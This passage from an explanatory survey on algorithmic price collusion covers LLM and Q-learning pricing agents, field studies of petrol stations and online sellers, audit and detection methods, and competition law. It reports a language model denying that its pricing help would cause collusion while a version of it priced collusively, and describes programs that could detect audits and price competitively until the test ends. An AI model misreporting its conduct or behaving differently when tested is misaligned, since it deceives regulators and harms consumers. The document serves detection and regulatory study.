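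In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) compared the reasons nine models gave for their prices with how they priced. They tested all nine in markets with two sellers and eight of them in markets with three. They checked whether the factors a seller said influenced its price were the ones that statistically predicted it, and whether the seller priced in line with its stated intention to compete or cooperate. GPT-5 did best on the first check, and its profit gain was 56 percent with two sellers and 27 percent with three. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest profit gains, at 98 and 36 percent. It did poorly on the first check but best on the second, writing of cooperation and pricing accordingly.

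A seller's reasoning can therefore be accurate even when its prices are high, so a monitor that looks only for dishonest explanations would miss these sellers. Lee and Park did not force any price cuts, and their method cannot distinguish punishment from an ordinary reaction to a rival's price. They also had only six runs per model in the tests with three sellers, so the ranking of models is uncertain.

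Asking a model directly is no more reliable. In October 2024, Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4, through ChatGPT, whether its help in setting prices would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers. It replied that it would not, and that such coordination is illegal and unethical in many places. An earlier version of the same model had charged supracompetitive prices in their experiments.

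## What has been observed where pricing software is in use?

In a simulation, an experimenter can read the sellers' tables, force a price cut and replay what follows. Economists who study real markets usually see only prices. They often do not know which firms use pricing software or whether it learns, and they cannot order a firm to undercut its rival. So they have to look for punishment in ordinary price movements, which also reflect costs and demand.

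### German petrol stations

The best-known field study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021), followed 16,027 German petrol stations from January 2016 to December 2018. German stations must report each price change within a minute to a government unit that makes the prices public. According to the trade press, AI-based pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017. No public record shows which stations adopted it, so Assad and colleagues inferred adoption from changes in how each station set its prices.

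They measured how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to a rival. For each measure, they tested every week as a possible turning point and kept the one with the strongest evidence. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of its turning points fell within four weeks of each other. By this rule, 3,323 stations had adopted, about a fifth of the total, and more than half did so in spring or summer 2017.

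Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the authors, summarise the version accepted for publication in an article with the same title. To identify adopters, that version no longer used the size of price changes, but added a measure of how strongly a station responded to oil prices and local weather. It again classed about a fifth of stations as adopters.

Stations that adopt new software may be better managed than others, or face different local conditions. Assad and colleagues therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of other stations of the same brand that had adopted, since a brand's head office may support new software for reasons unrelated to any single station. By this estimate, adoption raised margins by about 15 percent on average, according to Clark and Ershov.

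Assad and colleagues report in their 2024 article that margins in markets with two or three stations rose only if all the stations adopted pricing software. Clark and Ershov put that rise at almost 40 percent, compared with markets where no station adopted it. In the 2021 version of the article, Assad and colleagues report that margins in two-station markets rose by 38 percent, or 3.2 cents per litre, when both stations adopted. Drivers there paid about 4 cents more per litre, an increase of 3 percent.

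The rise came slowly. The table shows the 2021 estimates for two-station markets, compared with markets where neither station adopted.

| Time since both stations adopted | Change in margin, cents per litre | Change in the chance of answering a rival's price cut within five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | +0.6 | +6 percentage points |
| 7 to 12 months | +1.2 | +8 percentage points |
| More than 12 months | +3.9 | +23 percentage points |

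Only the last of the three margin changes is statistically significant at the 95 percent confidence level. It comes from markets where both stations had adopted pricing software by the end of 2017.

### How solid is the German result?

Both stations adopted in only about 100 of the nearly 1,300 two-station markets, so the estimates are imprecise. The statistical range around the 3.2-cent rise is about 1 to 5.5 cents. Another estimate is impossible if taken literally. In markets without adopters, the station that is usually more expensive undercuts the cheaper one on about 10 percent of days, yet the estimated fall in this figure more than a year after both stations adopted is 21 percentage points.

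The result also depends on the brand-based prediction. When Assad and colleagues compared stations before and after adoption without it, using the same controls, they found a negligible effect on margins. They expected this, because adopters differ from other stations in ways that can hide the effect. But the prediction corrects for these differences only if a brand's decision affects margins through the software alone. A head office that changed its pricing policy in 2017 without buying learning software could have produced the same turning points at many of its stations.

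Common costs are unlikely to explain this, because the margins exclude regional wholesale prices and tax, and the comparison controls for anything that affected all markets in the same month.

Better forecasts of demand would also help a station with no competitors. Adopters that were alone in their postcode gained 0.3 cents per litre, which could easily be chance, while other adopters gained 0.9 cents. The difference of 0.6 cents is not much larger than its likely statistical error, so the two-station markets provide a better test. A station with better forecasts should gain whether or not its rival has the same software, yet margins did not rise when only one station adopted.

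Assad and colleagues argue that if the programs had simply failed to learn to compete, margins would have been high at first and might have fallen later. Instead, margins rose only after a delay, which they see as a sign that the programs were learning to collude. Frick points out that the timing is hard to square with that explanation too. These stations change prices about once an hour, and at that pace the Q-learning sellers in the standard simulation would need many decades to learn to collude. If the stations' software did learn to collude, it must have learned much faster or started with training from elsewhere.

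### Do the stations retaliate?

When both stations in a market had adopted pricing software, the chance that one answered the other's price cut with its own within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points overall. The chance of following a price increase did not rise. Assad and colleagues conclude that the programs learn from each other's responses that undercutting is unprofitable, because the rival will follow immediately. If only one station has the software, it can still undercut a slower competitor and keep the extra customers for a while, which may be why margins rise only when both adopt it.

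This is the closest field evidence to the price wars in the simulations, but it has two weaknesses. First, a station counted as an adopter partly because of how fast it responded, so some increase in fast responses follows from the definition, though this can't easily explain why only responses to price cuts became more common. Second, a station may match a cut because it would otherwise lose customers that day. Nobody has checked whether the German stations' responses exceed the most profitable short-run reaction, as Tran and Yu did for language models, or measured whether a station that cut its price ended up worse off.

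It is also unclear what software the stations were running. Harrington (2024) writes that many German stations adopted a program from the Danish company a2i Systems, but a2i told Assad and colleagues that it had never been active in Germany. According to its published description, a2i's program repeatedly collects data on prices, sales and traffic, uses a neural network to predict the results of different choices, and sets prices to meet the owner's goals. The description does not mention exploration or Q-learning. Assad and colleagues think the program sounds more like one that adapts to its rivals' past behaviour than one that experiments, but they could not establish how it or any competing product learns.

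Friberg (2025), in *Pricing Algorithms*, knew which Swedish stations used which algorithm, and when. Only a handful used AI between 2021 and 2023. They changed prices much more often after adopting it, and their margins were somewhat lower on average, although they charged relatively more during the afternoon peak. Three of the four major chains used hand-written rules from outside suppliers. In markets with two stations, algorithms responded to price cuts faster than people did.

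Most of the Swedish algorithms followed fixed rules, so a fast response to a price cut is poor evidence that a program has learned to punish. The lower margins at the AI stations don't contradict the German result, because there were so few of these stations that there was probably little chance to observe two of them competing. The Swedish Competition Authority (2024) described AI fuel pricing in Sweden as experimental and warned that wider use could weaken competition.

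### Fast reactions that raise prices without collusion

Hand-written rules can also raise prices on their own. Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms?* gives the example of a retailer whose software always charges $3 less than its rival, in a market where the competitive price is $15. This aggressive-looking rule gives the rival little reason to cut its price, because the gap will be $3 whatever it charges. The rival does better by charging more, and the software then raises the retailer's price too.

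*Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) models firms that choose rules for responding automatically to rivals' prices and can differ in how often they change their own. In the model, simple rules can raise prices and make them differ between sellers even in a competitive equilibrium, where no firm uses threats to support collusion.

Suppose that, in the standard simulated market, seller 2's software sees seller 1's price and sets the most profitable reply before any customer buys. Seller 1's most profitable price is then about 1.64 under the demand formula, and seller 2 replies with about 1.545. Both prices are above the competitive price of 1.47. Seller 1 earns 0.237 and seller 2 earns 0.295, compared with 0.223 each under ordinary competition.

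If seller 2's price stayed at 1.545, seller 1 would gain by cutting its own to about 1.50. It does not, because it knows that the software would follow. Seller 2 is only maximising its profit in the current period and never gives up profit to punish its rival, but its behaviour could look much like retaliation in a price record.

The evidence behind the model comes from more than three million hourly prices that Brown and MacKay recorded for seven brands of allergy medicine at five major online retailers. Some retailers could change prices more often than others and respond automatically to their rivals. The data show what the software does but not how it was written, and the model does not require the software to learn. Retailers may also charge different prices because their costs or customers differ, so price differences alone do not prove that the model's mechanism is at work.

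These findings matter to shoppers who assume the lowest price they find is the competitive one. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) gives a hypothetical example in which a shopper searches for a pack of the allergy medicine Allegra and finds prices of $17, $14 and $13. If the retailers use pricing algorithms, all three prices could be above the competitive level.

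Assad and colleagues tested whether differences in speed were raising prices at German petrol stations. If they were, prices should have gone up when only one of two stations adopted pricing software. Prices did not rise, and the slower station's margin did not change either. This explanation seems to fit the prices of online medicines better than those of German petrol.

### Marketplace sellers that reset their prices

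Sellers on Amazon's marketplace often list the same product on the same page, and most purchases go to the offer that Amazon features there. Price weighs heavily in Amazon's choice of that offer. Many sellers therefore hire a repricing service, which receives a notice whenever a competing offer changes and responds using a rule the seller picked from a menu.

A typical rule undercuts the cheapest serious competitor by a small amount, down to a minimum the seller sets. A resetting rule does the same until it reaches the minimum, then jumps back to a high price. Suppose one seller's rule resets its price from $20 to $30. If its only competitor's rule is to charge one cent less, the competitor's price jumps to $29.99. The two then undercut each other until the next reset.

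*Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, by Musolff, finds that sellers cut their prices by 16.93 percent when they began using repricing tools, and market prices fell by 9.67 percent. But when a seller adopted a resetting rule in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, competitors' prices and market prices eventually rose by 11.4 percent. Musolff's model implies that the average price over a cycle will equal the monopoly price, and that cycles, which were still relatively rare in the data, could become much more common.

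People wrote these rules, so the high prices do not show that a program learned to collude. The same rules produce the price wars in every cycle, so the wars are not punishment for breaking an arrangement. The pattern is closer to the price cycles in Klein's simulations. Changes in common costs are unlikely to explain the cycles, since prices can go through a whole cycle in a couple of hours. Selective adoption is a more serious concern for the initial fall in prices, because some sellers may turn on a repricing tool when they have already decided to cut prices.

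Some suppliers of commercial repricing tools say their software learns. Calzolari and Hanspach (2024), in *Pricing algorithms out of the box*, found products ranging from fixed rules to self-learning AI, but their classification relies on the suppliers' own descriptions.

In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, Zhao and Berman (2025) combine simulations with Amazon data and argue that learning programs can lower prices when shoppers compare only a few products. The sellers in their study choose advertising bids as well as prices, and when they bid less, they can pass some of the savings on to shoppers. The field evidence is indirect. Zhao explains in a presentation of the work that the measure of algorithm use comes from correlations between prices, but sellers' prices can also move together because their costs or demand change at the same time.

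The US Federal Trade Commission accuses Amazon of exploiting the way algorithms have changed online pricing, according to Washington Monthly's *How Amazon's AI Algorithms Raise the Prices You Pay* (2026). Amazon denies this and says its systems keep prices low. The case is about an alleged monopolization strategy by one firm, which does not require rival programs to have learned to punish each other.

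### Independent agents and shared software

In the simulations, each seller has its own program, which learns about the rival only from market prices and the seller's own profits. In many of the best-known disputes, competitors instead use the same supplier's software, which may combine private data from several firms to recommend prices to all of them. Clark and Ershov compare this to a hub-and-spoke cartel, where firms coordinate through a third party instead of talking to one another. Their examples are the lawsuits over RealPage's software for apartment rents and Rainmaker's for Las Vegas hotel rooms.

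If one program sets prices for two competitors and maximises their joint profit, it can charge the monopoly price without any threat of retaliation, because neither competitor chooses its price independently. High prices under shared software are therefore no evidence that independent programs learn to retaliate. Two competitors could also buy the same software but keep their data and goals separate, in which case whether the programs retaliate would remain an open question.

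These cases cannot be told apart even in the German petrol study, because Assad and colleagues did not know who supplied each station's pricing software. They acknowledge that stations in the same market may have handed their pricing to a common provider. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of the software. Plaintiffs in a proposed class action in California accuse petrol stations of colluding through a pricing tool from Kalibrate, a supplier that has had contracts with German petrol brands, according to MLex's *Gas stations accused of algorithmic collusion to raise prices in California* (2026).

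No field study has yet shown that independent pricing programs learned to punish price cuts. To show this, researchers would have to establish that the programs learn, that they do not pool data or share a goal, and that a seller loses more from the response to a price cut than it gains from the cut. The German study found evidence of a faster response but established none of these three facts.

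## How can learned retaliation be detected, and can it be trained out?

The field studies inferred retaliation from market prices because the researchers could not run the firms' software. An investigator with a working copy of each program could force price cuts and calculate whether the cuts are profitable. Without such access, a regulator could restrict the data programs may use, or audit sellers' records of their own prices and sales.

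### Tests on a copy of the program

The steps below combine tests that earlier experiments used separately. The investigator first freezes each seller's policy and confirms that the frozen copy is the version that sets prices in the market.

1. *Map the resting prices.* Run the frozen policies from every possible pair of starting prices. If prices always settle near the competitive level, there is no collusion to explain. If every starting point leads to the same high prices, a return to those prices after a cut is not evidence of punishment, because prices would return after any disturbance.
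2. *Force price cuts.* Make each seller in turn cut its price, by small and large amounts, for one period and for several. Compare its total discounted profit with what it would have earned without the cut. If the rival does not react, retaliation is not what keeps prices high. If the rival reacts but the cut still pays, the retaliation is too weak to deter it. If the cut loses money, repeat it with the rival held at its usual price. A seller that still loses is being hurt by its own later prices.
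3. *Force price increases.* If an increase also starts a price war, the policies react to unusual prices in general. This weakens the case for punishment but does not refute it, since win-stay-lose-shift reacts the same way and can be an equilibrium.
4. *Calculate the best response.* Hold one seller's policy fixed and use dynamic programming to find the most profitable plan against it, then swap the sellers. If prices are high and neither seller could gain from any plan, the threat of lower future prices is deterring both of them. If one could gain, the size of the gain shows how incomplete the deterrence is. Repeating the calculation from every pair of prices shows whether carrying out the punishment is also in the punisher's interest.
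5. *Change the opponent.* Match each seller with sellers from other training runs and with scripted rivals, including one that never reacts and one that retaliates permanently. A seller that punishes undercutting by unfamiliar rivals has learned a general rule. A seller that doesn't may still have an effective threat against its original partner.

Details of a test's set-up can decide its result. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso start the match against the permanently retaliating rival at a high price. If the starting price were random, that rival would often treat it as a violation and begin punishing at once, making it indistinguishable from a rival that always charges the competitive price.

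The best-response calculation should count most, because it covers every plan a seller could follow, while forced price cuts test only a few. Most pairs in the 2026 audit would pass a test with a one-period price cut but fail this calculation.

The calculation requires a model of demand, and the policies must cover few enough situations to list. If n sellers each choose from m prices and remember the last l periods, there are m^(n×l) situations. Two sellers with fifteen prices and one period of memory face 225 situations. Adding a third seller raises this to 3,375, and giving the original two a second period of memory raises it to 50,625.

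### Reading the map without knowing the prices

*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) proposes a screen that needs no information about demand, costs or the competitive price. The investigator draws a dot for each pair of prices and an arrow from each dot to the pair that the frozen policies would choose next. The screen uses only the shape of the resulting graph.

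They derived it from a version of the standard market with three prices, for which they could list all 101 equilibria. In a simple competitive equilibrium, all nine dots lead directly to the pair of low prices. In a typical collusive one, almost every dot leads first to the pair of low prices and then to the high price. The map for two agents that punish each other should therefore have a bottleneck (a single dot that most routes pass through) and few dots that lead directly to the resting point.

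Eschenbaum and Meylahn then trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learning sellers with fifteen prices and discount factors from 0.1 to 0.95. The profit gain had a correlation of 0.67 with the size of the bottleneck and −0.67 with the number of direct routes. Among pairs of the most patient sellers with profit gains above 80 percent, the median pair had a bottleneck on the return route from 223 of 224 dots.

These correlations show that the map can help identify pairs with high profits, but not that the bottleneck deters price cuts. The map would have the same shape if sellers had simply learned to charge low prices after any unfamiliar pair of prices and then climb back. The screen doesn't calculate whether a price cut is profitable.

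The screen also misses permanent retaliation. Sellers that retaliate permanently never return to the high price after a cut, so most of the map leads to competitive prices and the high price is isolated. Of the 28 equilibria that the screen treats as competitive, 27 contain an isolated high price. Trained Q-learning sellers rarely reach these equilibria, but a firm could write a permanent retaliation rule by hand. Eschenbaum and Meylahn offer no cutoff that applies across markets, and they present the method as a way to choose policies for closer examination, not as a way to establish collusion.

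Firms could evade any test that relies on a copy of the program. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, compare the problem to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. A program might detect test conditions and price competitively until the test ends. Even a program not designed to evade the test may receive inputs in the market that testers didn't think to try. If the program keeps learning after it is copied, the copy soon becomes out of date.

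### Hiding the rival's prices

A simpler approach is to prevent punishment by restricting what the program can see. Harrington suggested that in a setting as simple as the standard simulation, the law could ban programs whose prices depend on a rival's past prices. He did not recommend this for real markets, where a seller has ordinary reasons to watch its competitors.

Courthoud tested sellers that could see only their own last price, and they still reached prices closer to the monopoly level than to the competitive one. Such a seller can punish itself through the formula that updates its table. When it cuts its price and earns more in that period, the formula also adds the discounted value of the table row for the new, lower price. In that row, the top-ranked choice is an even lower price, which earns little, so the entry for the original cut falls. Late in training, the seller almost never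 tries two consecutive cuts, so it does not discover that continuing to undercut would be profitable.

Hiding the rival's price removed retaliation but did not bring prices down to the competitive level. Eschenbaum and colleagues found that limiting what sellers can respond to can make collusion survive a change of partner, so hiding the rival's price could even make high prices more durable.

A program could also infer the hidden price from its own sales. In the standard market, a seller that charges 1.78 serves 41 percent of customers if its rival charges the same, and 30 percent if the rival cuts to 1.62. A drop this large is a good indication that the rival has cut its price, unless demand also fluctuates. This is a practical concern because the sellers in *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* learned to start price wars without observing what their rivals had done.

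### Retraining one seller

Courthoud proposes using the retraining experiment as a test instead. If a seller finds a more profitable strategy when retrained against its frozen rival, the test classifies the original pair as colluding.

Courthoud recognises that regulators could hardly order this retraining in a live market, because the retrained seller would lose money while it experimented and all its competitors would have to stop learning. He therefore developed a version that uses one seller's past data. For every combination of situation and price, the investigator takes the most recent profit and the situation that followed, then uses these records as a model of the market to calculate the best policy.

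The calculated policies were consistently more competitive than the originals when the sellers had been charging high prices, but not when the rival always charged the competitive price. In the standard market, however, the new policies did not earn significantly more. Courthoud suspects that they overfitted chance patterns in the data. Most price combinations rarely occur once exploration fades, so the latest record of one may show how the rival behaved long ago. A firm could weaken the test by letting its program explore less.

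The greater problem is that the test flags a pair if one seller can exploit the other, but sellers with a fully effective threat cannot exploit each other. Two sellers that use win-stay-lose-shift in the two-price market would pass, because neither can find a better strategy, while a seller that had just learned badly might fail. Retraining is therefore best at finding high prices that punishment does not fully protect. A profitable plan for exploiting the other seller counts as evidence of collusion in Courthoud's test, but as evidence against deterrence in the best-response calculation. An investigator also has to look at the price level, because high prices with no profitable plan are the clearest sign of a working threat.

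### Auditing a seller's records

The audit that Hartline and colleagues designed does not require the program or any rival's prices. It uses what the seller charged, how much it sold, and the probability with which its program chose each price. From these records, the auditor estimates the seller's swap regret, with its rivals' prices held fixed:

swap regret = sum over each price p of the largest average gain from charging some other price q whenever the seller charged p

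In the two-price market, suppose the rival always charges 1.93, while the seller charges 1.93 with 90 percent probability and 1.47 with 10 percent probability. If the seller replaced 1.93 with 1.47, it would earn 0.3679 instead of 0.3375 in nine periods out of ten. Its swap regret is therefore 0.9 × 0.0304, or about 0.027 per period.

The auditor does not know in advance how much the seller would have sold at 1.47, but can estimate it from the periods when the seller occasionally charges that low price. This happens in about 10 of every 100 periods, and the seller then serves 78 percent of customers. The auditor divides 0.78 by the 10 percent probability of that price, which gives 7.8 for each of those periods, and counts the other periods as zero. The average over 100 periods is 0.78, the correct figure.

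A seller that keeps its price high because it rightly expects retaliation has the same regret as one that has overlooked a profitable price cut, because the calculation leaves out the rival's reaction. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* notes that the audit can therefore catch both sellers that use strategies like tit-for-tat and sellers that make statistical mistakes. The audit does not distinguish between the two, which may be an advantage for a regulator concerned with high prices, but it means that high regret is not evidence of punishment.

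Regret is not always evidence of collusion. In the example based on Brown and MacKay's model, one seller charges 1.64 because it knows that its rival's software will respond instantly. With the rival's price held fixed at 1.545, the seller would earn 0.254 by charging 1.50, compared with 0.237 at 1.64. The audit would therefore record a regret of about 0.017 per period, even though neither firm punishes the other.

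### How much data the audit needs

The original audit worked only if the program had some chance of choosing each price in every round. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops this requirement and assumes the worst case that fits the data. Demand cannot rise when a seller raises its price, so sales at an untried price can be no higher than sales at the nearest lower price that the program might have chosen. If there is no lower price, the auditor assumes that every customer would have bought.

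The auditor then calculates regret for each cost the seller might plausibly have, takes the lowest result and adds a margin for error. The seller passes if this total is low enough, and missing information counts against the seller.

This makes the audit hard for programs to pass once they have stopped experimenting. A seller that always charges 1.47 in the standard market serves 47 percent of customers and earns 0.223. The auditor has no record of sales at 1.43, so it has to assume that all customers would have bought at that price, for a profit of 0.43. The seller fails although its price is competitive, and it could pass only by continuing to try other prices.

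Hartline and colleagues also calculate how many rounds are enough for a reliable verdict:

T ≥ 2 × ln(2k²/a) × (k × highest price / r)² × (1/m + 1)²

Here k is the number of prices, a is the accepted chance of error, r is the regret threshold, and m is the smallest probability the program gives to any price it might use. With ten prices up to 1, a 5 percent chance of error, a threshold of 0.01 and a smallest probability of 5 percent, the formula gives about 7.3 billion rounds. At one customer per second, this would take 232 years. The formula is a worst-case guarantee, and useful estimates may need much less data. In the authors' simulation, a million rounds gave informative results. The authors acknowledge that the method suits busy online markets best.

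### High prices with low regret

A seller can pass the audit even when its rival's behavior causes customers to pay high prices. In Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' example, the learner charges 0.5 against a rival that picks its price at random, and the learner has almost no regret. The rival earns 0.125 per round but could earn almost 0.5 by always charging slightly less than the learner, so its regret is about 0.37. Hartline and colleagues point out that their audit would catch such a seller. Auditing only one firm could miss the cause of the high prices.

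If every seller has low swap regret at its true cost, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium, a pattern in which no seller could profit by consistently replacing one of its prices with another, given the prices its rivals tend to charge at the same time. This extends the idea of the competitive price to sellers that respond to shared information, such as the day of the week.

A test based on ordinary regret, which compares a seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned, would be easier to pass. Hartline and colleagues give an example in which seller 1 can recognise customers who place a low value on both products and charges them 0.30. It charges everyone else 0.66, the same price as seller 2. Seller 1 earns an average of about 0.178 per customer, while the best single price would earn 0.177, so it has no ordinary regret. Replacing 0.66 with 0.60 would raise its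 profit to 0.191, and swap regret measures this missed gain. The 2025 paper proves that ordinary regret can also fail to detect high prices when neither seller has private information.

Uncertainty about a seller's costs is harder for an auditor to deal with. Hartline and colleagues simulated two Q-learning sellers without memory, whose unit costs were 0.1 and 0.2. They usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the 0.50 and 0.55 of the most profitable equilibrium. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but the same prices would have given a regret of only 0.003 at a cost of 0.3. With a pass mark of 0.006, the seller fails if the auditor knows its cost but passes if the auditor accepts that the cost might be 0.3.

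The program had reached prices that looked competitive for a firm with higher costs, even though its cost had not been misstated. A firm that wanted to evade the audit could produce the same result by entering an inflated cost. Hartline and colleagues suggest requiring outside suppliers of pricing software to record the costs their clients enter, and investigating which costs are reasonable in the market.

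### Penalising retaliation during training

In *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) try to prevent retaliation from forming. Their method, CURB, measures how much a seller's pricing depends on whether its rival has cut its price, then subtracts a penalty from the seller's profit during training.

The program looks at the last 500 periods and counts a rival's price as a cut if it is below the recent median. It then compares the seller's next prices in the two cases using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Suppose that a seller charges 1.54 in 80 percent of periods after a cut and 1.78 in the other 20 percent. When there was no cut, it charges 1.54 in 10 percent of periods and 1.78 in 90 percent. The distance is

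½ × (|0.80 − 0.10| + |0.20 − 0.90|) = 0.70.

Q-learning then uses an adjusted profit:

adjusted profit = profit − λ × distance

CURB measures profit as a fraction of monopoly profit. With a penalty strength λ of 0.2, the seller in this example loses 0.14 per period, or 14 percent of monopoly profit.

Two sellers that always charged the monopoly price would incur no penalty, because neither would respond to the other. CURB therefore adds what Sivachandran and Paleja call belief injection. Every 100 periods, it updates each seller's table with five invented experiences in which the seller undercuts its rival and the rival does not retaliate. This makes undercutting look more profitable.

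The main experiment used the standard market with fifteen prices and 20 runs of three million periods for each setting.

| Training | Seller 1's price | Seller 2's price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 1.814 | 1.824 | 88% |
| CURB, λ = 0.2 | 1.473 | 1.475 | 0.3% |
| CURB, λ = 0.5 | 1.473 | 1.475 | 0.2% |

A λ of 0.05 had almost no effect, and 0.1 had a partial one. With three sellers, it took a λ of 0.5 to bring the profit gain close to zero. CURB also worked when sellers chose quantities, and it substantially reduced profits when neural networks replaced the tables.

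Belief injection alone left profits near their usual level, and the penalty alone reduced them only partly. Yet when Sivachandran and Paleja trained sellers with the penalty alone, at a λ of 0.5, and then forced one to cut its price, its rival no longer responded. Removing the visible retaliation therefore did not always remove the high profits, which suggests that something else was helping to keep prices up.

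### What the guarantee covers

Sivachandran and Paleja also offer a theorem for two sellers. It concerns Abreu's penal codes, in which sellers follow an agreed path of prices and switch to a punishment path if someone departs from it. According to the theorem, if λ is large enough, no penal code with a real punishment can be a resting point of learning. If CURB identifies price cuts without error, the required strength is

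λ > R/ε, where ε = (1 − δ) × L/R.

R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible profit in one period, and L is the discounted loss that the punishment causes. In the standard market, as fractions of monopoly profit, R is about 1 and permanent retaliation costs the punished seller about 0.34 per period, so λ would have to be about 3. A milder punishment has a smaller L and needs a larger λ. The experiments used a λ of at most 0.5, so the theorem does not explain their results.

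The proof also appears to have a gap. At a resting point, the penalty is the same whatever price the seller charges next. Subtracting it lowers every entry in the seller's table by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged, a point already made in the proof. The proof then rules out the punishing policy because a policy that never punishes would avoid the penalty and earn more. But a Q-learning seller compares individual prices, not whole policies, so it cannot take that advantage into account. The penalty probably works in the simulations because it changes during training and lowers only the entry the seller has just used. This makes the prices it uses while retaliating look worse than prices it has not tried recently.

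The theorem also rests on a doubtful premise, that colluding Q-learning sellers follow penal codes. Sivachandran and Paleja describe this as a modelling assumption based on the 2020 experiment. But a penal code must be a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and very few pairs in that experiment met this standard. The theorem does not cover high prices sustained by mistaken estimates or by threats that a planner could exploit, and Sivachandran and Paleja leave open whether their measure would detect other kinds of collusion.

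### Retaliation or ordinary competition?

CURB's measure cannot separate punishment from an ordinary competitive response, because it uses total variation distance, which records how often prices differ but not by how much. Suppose a rival cuts its price from 1.78 to 1.62. A seller that cares only about current profit and expects the rival to repeat its last price would charge about 1.62 before the cut and about 1.54 after it. These prices always differ, so the distance is 1, the highest possible value. A seller that responded to the cut by charging the competitive price forever could not score higher.

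Sivachandran and Paleja point out that a seller that always charges the competitive price incurs no penalty. This is true in their simulations, where costs and demand stay the same. When costs or demand change, competing sellers have to adjust their prices. If the cost of fuel falls for two petrol stations and one cuts its price an hour before the other, the slower station will appear to be responding to its rival's cut. Training its pricing agent not to respond could leave the station charging too much.

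A better measure would subtract the response that maximises current profit from the agent's actual response and penalise only the difference, as Tran and Yu did when they tested language models. This would require an estimate of demand, which CURB was designed to avoid needing.

Some collusive rules would escape the penalty. CURB compares a seller's price with what its rival did one period earlier, so a rule that retaliates only after two periods might show little difference. CURB would also find almost no difference for Courthoud's sellers, which react only to their own past prices, even though they charged well above the competitive level.

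## What does competition law reach, and which rules have been proposed?

In most places, two firms do not break the law if their pricing programs learn, from market prices alone, to punish each other's price cuts. Cartel law prohibits agreements between competitors, and this kind of learning does not involve one.

### Punishment without an agreement

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. A plaintiff has to show an agreement, or "meeting of minds". Similar prices are not enough, even when each firm sets its price knowing that the others will react, which lawyers call conscious parallelism. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted that even without an agreement, sellers in a concentrated market may hesitate to undercut one another because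 rivals can easily notice and cut their own prices. This is very close to the behavior in the simulations.

Plaintiffs who have no direct proof of an agreement need "plus factors" in addition to parallel prices. The Third Circuit lists three: a motive to conspire, conduct against the firm's own interest, and signs of a traditional conspiracy. Most trained sellers in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* could have earned more by deviating from their learned policies. The weaker the deterrence, the more their high prices look like conduct against their own interest. A plaintiff could present this as a sign of conspiracy, but poor learning would explain it just as well.

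The Federal Trade Commission can also act against "unfair methods of competition", even without an agreement between firms. But in *du Pont v. FTC*, a 1984 case about petrol additives, an appeals court held that without an agreement the Commission needed evidence such as anticompetitive intent or the lack of a legitimate business reason. A firm that bought a program to maximise its profit would have a good argument that it had a legitimate reason and no anticompetitive intent.

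European law is similar. Article 101 of the EU treaty covers agreements and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with cooperation. In *Suiker Unie* (1975), the EU's Court of Justice held that firms must decide their policies independently but may adapt intelligently to what their competitors do or are likely to do. In *Wood Pulp* (1993), it held that parallel conduct proves a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation. If pricing agents learned independently, that would be another plausible explanation for their parallel conduct.

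This gap has a practical reason. The legal scholar Donald Turner argued in 1962 that courts could not sensibly order firms to ignore how their rivals would react, because a manager would not know how to obey except by setting prices irrationally.

Firms still cannot escape liability for a real agreement by blaming their software. In its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the European Commission compares a pricing algorithm to an employee or outside consultant working under the firm's control. The firm is therefore responsible for the program's conduct, but the comparison does not determine whether that conduct is unlawful.

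### Two hotel cases with the same software supplier

American courts have mostly dealt with competitors that use the same pricing software. Two appeals courts have ruled on hotels that bought pricing recommendations from Cendyn, the company that acquired Rainmaker. In both cases, the plaintiffs alleged that hotels accepted about 90 percent of the recommendations.

*Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025) concerned hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that licensed pricing software from Cendyn. The plaintiffs first claimed that the hotels had agreed among themselves to follow the software, but they abandoned that claim on appeal. They argued instead that Cendyn's separate licences with each hotel had together raised prices. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal because the licences did not stop any hotel from setting its own prices, and the hotels had as much reason to compete as before. The court compared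 Cendyn to a market research firm that several hotels hire independently.

The judges left open whether their analysis would have changed if Cendyn had shared each hotel's confidential information with the others. They also did not decide whether a firm restrains trade when it gives an outside supplier binding control over its prices.

The Third Circuit case concerned casino hotels in Atlantic City. These plaintiffs did claim that the hotels had agreed, and that the software used each hotel's private prices and occupancy figures to make recommendations to the others. According to the complaint, each hotel knew this and expected its rivals to follow the recommendations too. In 2022 the hotels together rented 5 percent fewer rooms than in 2019 but charged 25 percent more for them.

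On July 29, 2026, the court allowed the case to proceed, though the plaintiffs still have to prove their allegations. The court found the high prices especially suspicious because guests at a casino hotel also gamble, so an empty room costs the hotel more than the room rate. It could think of no reason other than collusion why the hotels had not cut prices. The simulations suggest another possible reason, since programs can keep prices high without an agreement or shared data. But the court also relied on the alleged exchange of private data, which independent learning would not explain.

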